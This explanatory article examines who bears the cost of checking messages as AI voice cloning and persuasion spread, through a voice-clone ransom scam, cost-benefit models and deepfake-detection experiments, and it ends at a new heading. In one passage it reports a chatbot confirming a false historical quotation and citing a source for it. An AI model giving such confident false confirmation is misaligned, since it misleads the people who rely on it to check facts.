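# Who checks what is real as AI persuasion and impersonation improve

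## What verification work is and why AI changes its cost

Verification work is the time, attention and money that people spend finding out whether a message, a claim or an identity is genuine. A bank clerk who asks for a passport is doing it, and so is a reader who looks up a quotation. With generative AI (software that produces text, images, speech or video), people can make convincing messages, voices and arguments with little time or money, but checking them still takes somebody's time. The checking can be done by the person who receives the message, by an institution such as a bank or a phone company, or by an AI system acting on their behalf. Researchers and advocates disagree about how to divide the work among them.

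### A call in a daughter's voice

On 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. Del Mastro (2026) described the next five and a half hours to the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging in *The Worst Day of My Life*. A man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, and then she heard her daughter's voice, crying and apologising. The man said he had taken her daughter on the orders of a cartel boss, who wanted $20,000. He kept Del Mastro on the line while she went from shop to shop sending money to Mexico. Her husband joined her on the way, and between them they sent $5,400 in four payments. About four hours into the call, she heard the voice again. At the end, the man told her that her daughter was waiting at the entrance of a Walmart, but nobody was there. Del Mastro rang her daughter, who answered quietly from work.

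Leib (2026) describes the use of AI only as "suspected" in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*. This caution is sensible because a terrified parent might also mistake a stranger's sobbing for her child's. The same checks were available whether or not the voice was AI-generated.

| Who | What they could have checked | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
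| Del Mastro | Ring her daughter; ask the voice for a family password | The caller cut the voice off, and said she would not see her daughter again if they lost touch |
| Her husband | Ring the daughter; look up her phone's location | He did not know what had happened when his wife left, and later he was under the same threats |
| Staff at the transfer counters | Ask why a customer with an open phone line was sending cash abroad | The caller had told her not to talk in the shop |
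| The couple's banks | Question an unusual withdrawal | Bank staff see the withdrawal but not the call behind it |
| The phone company | Confirm the caller's right to use the number displayed | A valid number is no evidence of who is speaking |
| A voice-cloning company, if the caller used one | Confirm that the owner of the voice had consented | The victim has no part in this check and no way to prompt it |
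| Police | Find the daughter | Somebody has to alert them during the call |
| An AI assistant | Listen in, and warn of a synthetic voice or a known scam script | It needs access to the call from the start |

Bank employees are trained to notice customers who are being coached over the phone, according to Benda (2026), who testified to the same committee for the American Bankers Association. The phone network's check is narrower. US carriers use a framework called STIR/SHAKEN to pass on caller identity information unaltered, but it fails if the first carrier vouches for a false number. In Del Mastro's case, even a perfect version would have confirmed only that the call came from a stranger's number.

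By far the easiest check in the table was a call to the daughter, and that call ended the fraud. Del Mastro later said "I didn't question it at all" (Quigley, 2026, *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*). But to make that call, even a doubting parent would have had to hang up on a man who had threatened her child. A check is harder to make when the checker fears what will happen while she makes it, and a skilled fraudster increases that fear.

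### Three forms of checking

Inspecting the content means studying the message itself, for example by listening for an unnatural pause, looking for spelling mistakes, or asking whether the evidence supports the claim. Checking the source or channel means finding out who sent the message and by what route. Looking for independent corroboration means consulting a person or record the sender doesn't control. Stanford University's *Civic Online Reasoning*, a free school curriculum that draws on observation of professional fact-checkers, teaches a close variant in which students ask who is behind a piece of information, what the evidence is, and what other sources say.

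AI weakens these forms unevenly, and content inspection suffers most. Consumer advice has long been to look for poor grammar and visible flaws in images, and Benda still considers these clues useful, though less reliable. Ben Winters, who directs work on AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, told the senators in *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) that text generators now write scam messages without the mistakes that people have learned to spot. Source checks fail where criminals can forge the channel, for instance by making a bank's real number appear on caller ID.

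Independent corroboration holds up better, but criminals work to fake independence. During Del Mastro's call, a second man came on the line as the enforcer. In other family-emergency scams, an accomplice plays the lawyer or the police officer. Benda describes frauds that run from an advertisement through text messages and a video call to a website. Each step seems to confirm the last, although one group controls them all. The usual remedy is a separate-channel check, which means confirming a request by another route, such as calling a number already known, never one that came with the message.

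### False accepts, false rejects and base rates

A false accept is treating something fake or false as genuine, and a false reject is the reverse. Del Mastro's payments resulted from a false accept; hanging up on a daughter who really was in danger would have been a false reject. Anyone can avoid false accepts by believing nothing, but they would then turn away every honest plea. "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything," a cybersecurity expert said in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*.

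Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks false rejects (he calls them false positives) are the harder error for a detection system to keep down. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he compares a detector that keeps flagging real callers to car alarms, which everyone ignores.

A warning's usefulness depends on the base rate, the share of all messages of a given kind that are fake. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 10,000 calls are fake, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1 in 100 genuine calls. It would raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them for genuine calls. If half of all calls were fake, about 99 in 100 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

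Base rates also differ between kinds of message, so people can limit their checks to the kinds where fakes are common and where the loss a check is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking. Farid and his wife have a safe word, but they use it only when something dramatic happens. Erin West, of the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, gave Quigley a similar rule: a message that causes anxiety and demands an immediate transfer of money is a scam. Her rule will reject some genuine messages, but if an emergency is real, calling back can usually confirm it in time.

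### Who is speaking, and whether it is so

Impersonation is posing as a particular person or organisation, here with an AI-made voice, face, document or writing style, to deceive people about who is speaking. Persuasion is trying to change what people believe or do through claims and arguments. It can mislead people about what is true even when the persuader uses their real name.

People can say briefly and with certainty whether a message sent in their name came from them. Farid told Scientific American that a lawyer working with him on a sensitive case once received a call from Farid's number, in Farid's voice. The lawyer grew suspicious and called back to ask whether Farid had made the call. Farid said he had not, and the two agreed on a code word for the rest of the case.

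Checking a suspicious call through a separate channel works only if someone answers. *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (City of Lawrence, 2025) describes a woman who was told that a man was holding a gun to her mother's head. The caller ID showed her mother's phone, and she could hear her mother's voice in the background. Her mother was not answering her phone. Police traced it to the mother's workplace through a location-sharing app and were preparing to surround the building when the phone began to move. When nobody answers, other people have to do the checking, and it takes them much more effort.

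There is often nobody to call to check a persuasive claim. *Digital literacy in the AI era (Part 1)* (Peterkin, 2025) introduces a podcast in which Sam Wineburg, an emeritus professor of education at Stanford, describes asking ChatGPT to verify a quotation that supposedly shows Japan was ready to surrender before the atomic bombings. The chatbot confirmed the quotation and named a source, but Wineburg, who has written on the subject, knew this was wrong. A historian can settle a point like that in an archive, but whether the United States had to drop the bomb depends on many such points, on how to weigh them, and on moral judgement.

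The work of checking an argument grows with its claim density, the number of checkable factual claims that a speaker makes in a conversation. A checker also has to consider how the claims were selected, because a speaker can mislead with true ones. *Design Sketches* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, outlines a tool that would flag misleading rhetoric as people read. The tool would break a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the passages that the text cites, test for each type of fault, and choose which faults were serious enough to show. On Forethought's rough assumptions, a person reads 600 sentences in an hour, and five AI queries per sentence, at 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) each, come to 3 million tokens. These would have cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars at the prices of the time. Thousands of readers could share that cost for a published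 article, but not for a private conversation.

Many frauds combine the two. Winters recounts a 2023 campaign in which fake videos of Elon Musk promoted a cryptocurrency platform called "Quantum AI". Musk's office could have confirmed whether he had endorsed it, but an investor would still have had to check whether the promised profits were plausible.

### What effort used to do

Convincing messages used to take effort or skill to produce. A fluent letter took education and time, a familiar voice had to come from its owner or a gifted mimic, and a long, informed argument had to come from someone who had done the reading. None of this proved honesty, but it limited the number of such messages, so receivers could treat fluency or a known voice as weak evidence of honesty without doing any work themselves.

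*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in Schneier on Security, describes what happens when AI removes the effort of writing. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions because AI had written so many of them. Courts, academic journals, legislators and newspaper letters pages now face similar surges. All of them had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received, and the people who handle the text cannot keep up.

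AI is changing fraud in the same way. Benda observes that a cloned voice removes one of the main reasons a victim might doubt a call. Romance and investment scams once needed a person to keep up each false relationship for weeks or months, but AI lets one group run many of them at once, around the clock. Winters cites a consultancy's forecast that AI will cut the cost of operating a scam by 90 percent or more within a few years. The exact figure deserves little weight, but it is hard to doubt that AI will make scams cheaper to run.

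The old filter favoured people who could hire a writer and routinely rejected honest people who wrote badly or in a second language. Schneier and Sanders welcome the spread of writing help for that reason, but object when people use it to deceive.

### Four views of who should check

Wineburg believes that individuals should learn to check what they see online. He teaches lateral reading, a habit he and his colleagues observed in fact-checkers, who leave an unfamiliar website and open new tabs to find out who is behind it. His example in Peterkin's podcast is a nutrition institute with scientific reports and a peer-reviewed journal. A few seconds of searching elsewhere shows that it has funding from soft-drink and confectionery companies. In Education Next's *Are You Digitally Smarter Than a 5th Grader?* he argues that AI has made the ability to verify more necessary. Wineburg and Ziv (2025),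 in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, tell teachers not to wait for AI companies to fix their models, because students can already learn to demand sources from a chatbot and evaluate them. Much depends on whether people use such training when they are tired or frightened. They also have to feel able to stop and look elsewhere, which Del Mastro did not during the call.

Winters argues that the responsibility belongs with institutions. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to online scams of all kinds in 2025, and he told the senators that individual vigilance "is no longer a sufficient defense". His organisation describes a "scam stack" in which data brokers sell the personal details, phone and advertising networks deliver the message, payment firms move the money, and slow reporting systems fail the victim afterwards. Farid would start by making companies legally liable for harm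 from their products that they knew about or should have known about. Benda, who speaks for the banks, agrees that older people should not have to tell a loved one's voice from a synthetic one on their own, but the new duties he proposes fall mainly on phone companies and online platforms. Even if institutions should do the checking, it is still unclear which ones should, and each can point to another that had an earlier chance to check.

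Forethought proposes giving much of the work to AI checkers, systems that a person or platform can ask whether something is true or authentic. Its designs include notes on misleading content across the whole internet, track records for public figures, and "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools that help people make better decisions in real time. Gen, a security company with a commercial interest in the trend, reports that users who once asked a friend about a suspicious message now ask ChatGPT. AI checkers do not get tired, but they can be wrong, so users have to judge when to trust them. Forethought accepts that AI could make matters much worse, and it thinks getting people to adopt these tools and trust them appropriately will be harder than building them. Schneier and Sanders also favour defensive AI tools but do not expect them ever to win the contest outright.

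Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) think others have overstated the burden, and argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that generative AI has influenced elections less than prominent voices feared. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* adds that people with such fears focus on the supply of misinformation and overlook the reputations that trusted sources have to protect. False text was always easy to write, and a news outlet that used AI to mislead would risk ruin once competitors exposed it. If people mostly rely on sources they know, they do much of their checking once, when they decide whom to trust, and more fakes elsewhere add little to their work. This argument is about news and elections, and it is weaker for impersonation, which exploits trust that somebody else has earned. For example, the voice on Del Mastro's phone seemed to belong to her daughter, whom she had known for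 37 years.

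## Models of when checking is worth its cost

People who rely on sources they know, as Simon and Altay describe, trust some messages without checking them and ignore many others. Kuhle's *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models when it makes sense to trust, ignore or check. The model is about scientists who face more papers than they can read, but the reasoning applies to anyone who receives messages that may be false.

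### Ignore, check or trust

Suppose a message is genuine with probability p. Acting on it brings value V if it is genuine and does damage D if it is false. A check costs c and shows whether the message is genuine.

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Ignore the message | 0 |
| Trust it without checking | pV − (1 − p)D |
| Check it, and act only if it is genuine | pV − c |

Checking beats ignoring the message when pV is greater than c, and it beats trusting the message when the expected damage, (1 − p)D, is greater than c. Checking is therefore the best choice only when p is between c/V and 1 − c/D. Below that range, the message is too unlikely to be genuine to be worth checking, and above it, the risk is too small.

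If V = 1 and D = 2, a check with cost c = 0.1 is worthwhile when p is between 0.10 and 0.95. At c = 0.4, the range shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.80. The range disappears when c reaches VD/(V + D), which is 2/3 here. At any higher cost, the receiver does best to never check, trusting every sender who is right more than two-thirds of the time and ignoring everyone else.

In Kuhle's model, c depends on how many papers compete for readers' attention. Readers in a field have a limited amount of attention between them, and c is what they give up by spending some of it on one paper instead of another. When writing takes less effort, authors write more. If the effort halves, an author with a given readership writes twice as many papers. More papers then compete for the same attention, so c rises and the range narrows from both ends, with readers skipping unknown authors and not checking well-known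 ones.

The effect can be large. In one of Kuhle's illustrations, authors' reputations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and V and D are again 1 and 2. At first, c is about 0.35, and readers check about half of all papers. If the cost of writing then falls by 90 percent, c rises to about 0.64. Readers now check only papers by authors who are right 64 to 68 percent of the time, which make up about 6 percent of all papers. They check as many papers as before, but there are about nine times as many papers.

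Kuhle cites a peer-review experiment consistent with this account. The share of referees who recommended rejecting a paper was 23 percent when it carried only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 48 percent when it was anonymous, and 65 percent when it carried only a junior co-author's name. Reputation clearly swayed the referees, but the experiment did not test whether they rely on it more when writing takes less effort.

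All this assumes that AI makes writing easier but doesn't speed up checking. Kuhle proves that the range depends only on the readers' total attention times the effort of writing, divided by the attention that one check takes. If AI reduces the attention per check by a larger proportion than the effort of writing, the range widens again. In a second illustration, a check takes a quarter of the attention it used to by the time the effort of writing has halved, and readers check every paper. Kuhle also considers using AI summaries to save attention, but they can repeat errors that many AI-written papers share.

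In Kuhle's model, authors cannot pose as one another, which matters when applying the rule to fraud. An impersonator does best by imitating a sender above the range, because nobody checks that sender's messages. As writing gets easier, more trusted names move out of the range, which may make impersonation more profitable.

### A five-dollar call-back

The same rule applies to requests for money. Suppose the receiver gains $50 by meeting a genuine request and loses $5,000 by paying a fraudster. A call-back takes $5 worth of time. The table shows the cost of each policy over 10,000 requests, compared with knowing for free which requests are genuine.

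| Fraudulent requests in 10,000 | Trust all | Call back on all | Ignore all | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $499,950 | Trust |
| 10 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $499,500 | Trust or call back |
| 100 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $495,000 | Call back |
| 9,000 | $45,000,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Call back or ignore |
| 9,900 | $49,500,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | Ignore |

If a call-back costs $5 and a successful fraud costs $5,000, calling back is worthwhile once fraud exceeds 1 request in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, people would spend $50,000 worth of effort to stop one $5,000 loss. When more than 90 percent of requests are fraudulent, genuine ones are too rare to be worth looking for. The thresholds also depend on how much is at stake. If a fraudster could take $500,000, a $5 call-back would be worthwhile once fraud exceeded 1 request in 100,000.

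The quality of the check also matters. Kuhle shows that when a check misses some errors, the range of conditions in which it is worth using still narrows from both ends as its cost rises. In the money example, a $5 check that caught only half of all frauds would be worth its cost only if between 1 in 500 and about 1 in 57 requests were fraudulent. If fraud were more common, the receiver would do better to ignore the requests, because too many frauds would pass the check. People who look for flaws in the message itself may be relying on a similarly weak check, since AI removes many of the flaws.

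### Herley's case against security advice

A person who never calls back to check is behaving sensibly if the fraud rate is 1 in 10,000. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this argument about computer users. Security experts often thought users were lazy because they chose weak passwords, did not read web addresses and clicked past warnings. Herley replied that attacks hit a few people occasionally, while security advice takes up everybody's time every day. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, a precaution that takes each user more than 0.98 seconds a day wastes more time overall than the attack does.

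Real advice required much more. The US government's computer emergency team offered 51 tips, each linking to at least a page of text. Herley estimated that if users spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing (fake sites and messages that steal login details), their time would cost about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. Banks also absorbed most of those losses, so the users' effort would mainly have saved the banks money. Herley found no evidence that any of the browser warnings users saw about faulty security certificates pointed to a real threat.

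Herley's argument depends on low base rates and small losses, and AI could raise both. In the first example, the time worth spending grows in proportion to the number of victims, so if the attack hit 10 percent of users a year, nearly ten seconds a day would be reasonable. Losses have already grown. Herley valued the time of 180 million internet users at $14.50 an hour, so a minute a day from each of them costs about $16 billion a year. Americans reported more than that in scam losses in 2025, nearly $21 billion, but that figure covers far more than phishing, and no single habit would prevent all of it. Spending a minute a day reading web addresses is therefore probably still not worthwhile, but spending it on a universal precaution that prevented a large part of the losses could now be.

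The case for selective checks improves much sooner. In the money example, calling back on all 10,000 requests wastes $45,000 when 1 is fraudulent and saves $450,000 when 100 are. Someone who receives one such request a year cannot tell from experience which rate applies, but a bank or phone company that handles millions of them has a better chance.

Quick screening can also direct careful checks to where they are most useful. In *Epistemic Throughput*, Lei You (2026) studies a system that quickly screens K records and then carefully checks B of them. The information gained per careful check is proportional to h + k√(JK/B), where h is the share of records that would repay a careful check, J measures how well the screening picks them out, and k is a constant of at most about 0.59. If K grows a hundredfold and B stays the same, the second term grows tenfold, up to the point where every careful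 check is useful. Even a poor filter can therefore help a great deal. However, Lei You assumes that nobody is trying to fool the filter, as a fraudster would. The gains are also much smaller unless a few records have very high scores.

When people have limited effort, they must accept or discard some messages they would like to check. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulated 200 users reading lists of answers, half of them written by AI. The users accepted, checked or discarded each answer depending on their trust in that type of source, the stakes and the effort they had left. They checked 34.5 percent of the answers, compared with 70.2 percent when their effort was unlimited, and the limit raised a measure of serious mistakes by about 4 percentage points. The simulated users were programmed to accept an answer when they wanted to check it but had too little effort left. Real people might discard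 it instead, and would then wrongly reject more answers and wrongly accept fewer.

### When senders adapt

In these models, senders do not change what they disclose when checking gets cheaper. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) lets senders adjust what they disclose, and finds that cheaper checking can leave receivers worse informed. The sender could be a company that wants customers to accept its product. The company can pay for a test but must publish the result. Customers see the result and then decide whether to pay for their own inspection, which reveals the truth.

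Suppose one product in five is good, and customers accept a product if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Inspections are expensive at first, and the company finds it worthwhile to run a test that rules out 60 percent of products and leaves the others with an even chance of being good. A customer inspects 60 percent of the products that pass. Between the test and the inspections, the customer learns the truth about 84 percent of all products.

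Now suppose the average cost of an inspection falls by 40 percent. If the company kept testing, customers would inspect every product that passed and reject the bad half. The test would no longer repay its cost, so the company stops testing. Customers now inspect 40 percent of all products instead of 24 percent, but these are now the only products whose quality they know for certain. Their average loss, including mistakes and inspection costs, rises from 0.14 to 0.16, on a scale where a wrong decision costs 1. The company is also worse off. This example is one case of a result that Lukyanov and Safaryan prove for a range of costs, when customers need similar levels of confidence before they accept.

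The harm arises because the company can withdraw a test that is expensive to run. A law requiring it to keep testing would reverse the result and lower customers' average loss to 0.10. If the test were cheap enough, cheaper inspections would not reduce the amount of information the company publishes. The model fits companies that commission audits better than it fits fraudsters, who have no honest test to withdraw.

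*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) finds that a company selling AI writing tools can respond to more checking in a way that leaves employers knowing less. In the model, job applicants can buy AI help with their written applications, and employers can also hold supervised work trials, where AI can do less of the work. If a rule makes employers provide more room for trials, a monopoly seller of the AI tool may stop serving stronger applicants and start serving weaker ones. Both groups then submit the same applications, so the employer learns less. This result depends on the monopoly, because when several companies with the same technology compete on price, applications and trials together reveal which applicants are able.

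### Checking that helps other people

A person who checks a rumour and decides not to pass it on protects everyone who would have heard it next, but has to do all the work of checking. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, show that too few people will check as a result. In their model, the signs of quality that everyone relies on become more accurate as more readers verify what they read. Nobody pays readers for helping others in this way, so they verify only as much as suits them.

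Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add that people's checks can make their neighbours' checks more productive. If everyone has the same position in the network, each person chooses this amount of effort:

(θ − λμq) / (c − φα)

Here θ is the value of accuracy, c sets the cost of effort, and φα is the strength of the help neighbours give each other. The share of information that comes from AI is μ, its distortion is q, and λ is how strongly that distortion discourages checking. People maximising the group's total payoff would replace φα with 2φα, because they would also count the help they give. With c = 1 and φα = 0.25, individuals check a third less than would be best for the group.

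In this formula, people check less as AI content spreads or gets worse, because Bos and Bosi subtract the term λμq from the benefit of checking. They reason that checks take longer and are less reliably rewarded when there is more distorted AI content. This is plausible for someone reading about a complicated subject, but in the call-back example, a rise in fraud from a low level makes checking more worthwhile. If people respond to worse content by checking more, or if AI tools make checking easier in such conditions, the effect on effort reverses. People would still check too little, because they would still ignore the benefit to their neighbours. Bos and Bosi conclude that individual checking is generally not enough to stop errors from growing, and that regulators also need to have AI output filtered before it spreads.

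A low rate of checking is not always a sign of harm. In an extension of their model, Lukyanov and Safaryan let one customer's findings reach all the others with some probability. As sharing becomes more likely, each customer inspects less, hoping to learn from someone else. If the company's public information stays the same, customers are still better off on average, because they do fewer inspections and sometimes learn the answer from others. Customers in this model inspect less when others inspect more, while people in Bos and Bosi's network check more when others do. Which is more realistic probably depends on whether a finding is easy to pass on, since a warning about a particular phone number is easier to share than a habit of reading carefully.

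### The delegation dilemma

People who use AI in their work also have to decide how much of its output to check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five approaches. The most careful users accept a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it themselves, and the least careful accept whatever the AI produces unless an error is obvious. Users in between audit each output, develop it with the AI over several rounds, or check only when the stakes are high.

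Hila argues that sensible individual choices can lower the standard for everyone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two analysts rely on each other's reports. If both check their AI drafts, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one checks, that analyst gets 1 for the extra work and the other gets 4. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both get 2 when they could have had 3.

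The habit of delegating can then be hard to break. Hila writes the benefit of delegating as P(n)/C + rn, where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved and r is the advantage of working as others do. Beyond some level of adoption, quality falls because unchecked errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. But the advantage of conforming keeps growing, and a careful worker who produces less falls behind.

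Hila assumes this order of payoffs and does not measure it. An analyst held responsible for the errors in an unchecked report might be better off checking, which would remove the dilemma. Hila expects institutions to change the payoffs in this way, through audits, penalties and requirements to disclose AI use and record where content came from. In small groups, open discussion of what people owe each other may be enough. Hila also thinks a mixed outcome is plausible, in which a lasting minority of careful users keeps the rest from giving up on checking altogether.

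### The cost of automating and the cost of verifying

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the comparison between producing and checking to the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to emerge, divided by the expert's experience. Doubling computing power therefore halves the cost of automation without changing the cost of verification.

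They define the "measurability gap" as the difference between the share of tasks that AI can do affordably and the share that people can verify affordably. As this gap widens, companies have a reason to use unverified AI output, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. The number of people who can verify may also shrink, because experts gain experience by doing routine work when they are junior, and AI is taking over that work.

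The gap keeps widening in this model because verification remains tied to human time and experience. This is partly a matter of definition. When software can carry out a check, such as running a test on a piece of code, Catalini and colleagues count it as part of doing the task rather than as verification. Verification therefore includes only the checks that software cannot do, and the model does not predict how many of these will remain. If AI took over checks faster than it took over new kinds of work, people would have less and less to verify, much as in Kuhle's favourable case. Catalini and colleagues doubt this would be safe, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks.

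Their formula also suggests that impersonation will be easier to deal with than persuasion. The named sender can usually confirm or deny a message within minutes, and software could ask them automatically. If that reduced the cost of a call-back from $5 to 5 cents, calling back would be worthwhile even if only 1 message in 100,000 were fraudulent. A claim that an investment will do well can take years to settle, so the argument for it may stay expensive to check even with much better AI.

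## Experiments on spotting fake voices, faces and text unaided

The easiest check is to look or listen for something odd. Its value depends on how many fakes people catch this way and how many genuine messages they wrongly reject. Researchers measure both by giving people a series of clips, pictures or passages, often half of them made by AI, and asking which are fake.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5 percent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 48.9 to 62.1, so the evidence up to 2024 did not show that people do better than guessing. People scored 62 percent on audio, 57 on video, 53 on images and 52 on text, but the order is uncertain. The audio figure is based on eight results and has a confidence interval from 38 to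 83.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 containing 34 estimates of accuracy. Eight were clearly above chance: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text. But twelve of the studies had fewer than 25 judges, so some may have been too small to detect a real ability.

### A listening game, played twice

These averages mix very different fakes and judges. Researchers ran an online game in 2021 and again in 2025–2026, which allows a closer comparison over time. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*) played people one clip at a time and asked whether it was authentic or fake. Players could replay the clip before answering. The game then showed them the correct answer and a detection program's verdict.

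Each clip had an even chance of being real. For a fake, the game first chose one of 13 speech-generating systems, favouring those that earlier players had found hard to detect. Each system's weight was 1 − (detection rate / 1.03), so a system that fooled half the players came up about 13 times as often as one that 99 percent of them spotted. Accuracy on fakes was therefore measured on a deliberately difficult mix.

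*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated the game with the same interface and sampling rule but used 138 systems, including commercial voice-cloning services.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Correct on fake speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Correct on real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

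The measures in the last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. The theory assumes that each clip gives a listener some impression of fakeness, and that the listener calls a clip fake when this impression is above some cut-off. Fake clips give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from real and fake clips overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions from real and fake clips, in standard deviations. Bias is the position of the cut-off, where zero is neutral and a negative number means the listener leans towards answering "fake".

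Let H be the share of fakes that people call fake, and F the share of real clips that people call fake. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In 2021, the hit rate (H) was 0.729 and the false-alarm rate (F) was 0.273, which gives a sensitivity (d′, or z(H) − z(F)) of 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21. In 2026, H was 0.712 and F was 0.359, which gives a d′ of 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92.

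Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all recordings but "are not worse at detecting synthesis artifacts". However, the 2026 players were both more suspicious and less able to distinguish between the real and fake clips they heard. Their accuracy on fakes was stable when it should have risen, because a more suspicious listener should catch more fakes as well as reject more real clips. If players had kept their 2021 sensitivity and become suspicious enough to reject 35.9 percent of real speech, they would have caught about 80 percent of the fakes, rather than the 71 percent they did catch.

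It doesn't follow that people's hearing or judgement has declined, because both the fake and real clips were different. The real ones came from three collections that the first game had not used. The 2026 players also had less practice, with about 20 judgments each compared with 32, partly because Müller and Choong kept anyone who had played five rounds, while the earlier study required ten. Researchers would have to play both sets of clips to the same listeners to separate these causes.

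The 2026 average also combines systems that were not equally easy to detect. Players spotted 75.4 percent of fakes from an older type of speech generator, but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services, which fraudsters can easily obtain. At the same rate of false alarms, sensitivity to the commercial voices was about 0.65.

### When fakes are rare

Half the clips in the game were real, but most people receive far more real calls than fake ones. Suppose 1 clip in 100 is fake, and listeners judge 10,000 clips as accurately as the 2026 players did.

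| | Called fake | Called real |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake clips | 71 | 29 |
| 9,900 real clips | 3,554 | 6,346 |

Of the 3,625 clips that listeners call fake, only 71, or about 2 percent, are fake. A verdict of "fake" therefore raises the probability that a clip is fake from 1 percent to about 2, and a verdict of "real" lowers it to a little under half a percent.

Because fakes are rare, listeners could say "fake" only when they were very sure. With a sensitivity of 0.92, a listener strict enough to call only 1 in 100 real clips fake would catch about 8 percent of the fakes, and more than nine in ten of the clips they called fake would still be real.

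Such a weak signal rarely changes what a person should do. In the earlier example of a $5 call-back that prevents a $5,000 loss, calling back is worthwhile if more than 1 request in 1,000 is fraudulent. If listeners judged callers' voices as accurately as the 2026 players judged clips, their judgment would affect the decision only when the fraud rate was between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 450. At lower rates, calling back is not worthwhile even if the voice sounds fake, while at higher rates it is worthwhile even if the voice sounds real.

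### Clones, scam scripts and distraction

The commercial voices in Müller and Choong's game gave similar results to an earlier test of voice cloning. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings each. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones, a sensitivity of about 0.73.

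Another 304 people listened to pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some voices were AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They rarely mistook two real people who sounded alike for one person. A clone can pass as a particular person even to listeners who can tell similar voices apart.

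Unlike Müller and Choong's players, these listeners leaned slightly towards answering "real". The participants in an experiment on distraction, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), did too. The players' growing suspicion in the listening game may therefore not extend to other groups of people or other clips.

Gohsen and colleagues played clips of newsreaders' real and cloned voices to 30 people aged 20 to 36. In one condition, participants also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They judged 68 percent of clips correctly without this task and 66 percent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They then scored 75 percent when the voices accompanied news footage that did not show the speaker. The footage may have helped them concentrate, but everyone saw it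 last, after 48 practice clips. Watching digits is a mild distraction, and 19 of the 30 found the double task no harder than listening alone, so the result is weak evidence of how well a parent would judge a voice while believing that somebody is threatening her child.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, came closer to that situation with the openings of scam calls. They wrote four scripts about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize, and had human speakers and AI voices deliver each both calmly and urgently. Their 22 participants identified 37.5 percent of the voices correctly. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but participants could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, and choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33 percent. Better evidence that participants struggled is that their sensitivity, or ability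 to tell AI voices from human ones, was close to zero. They judged most of the AI clips to be human and correctly identified fewer than half of the human clips.

Participants treated "um", pauses and stumbles as signs of a human speaker, but the scripts for the AI voices contained them too. With only two human speakers and two AI voices, the results may depend heavily on those four. Even labelling every voice correctly would not show participants which callers to trust, because a criminal can use his own voice and a bank can use a synthetic one for an honest reminder. All 16 clips were scam calls, so the task did not test whether participants could tell scams from honest calls.

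### Newer fakes are not always harder to spot

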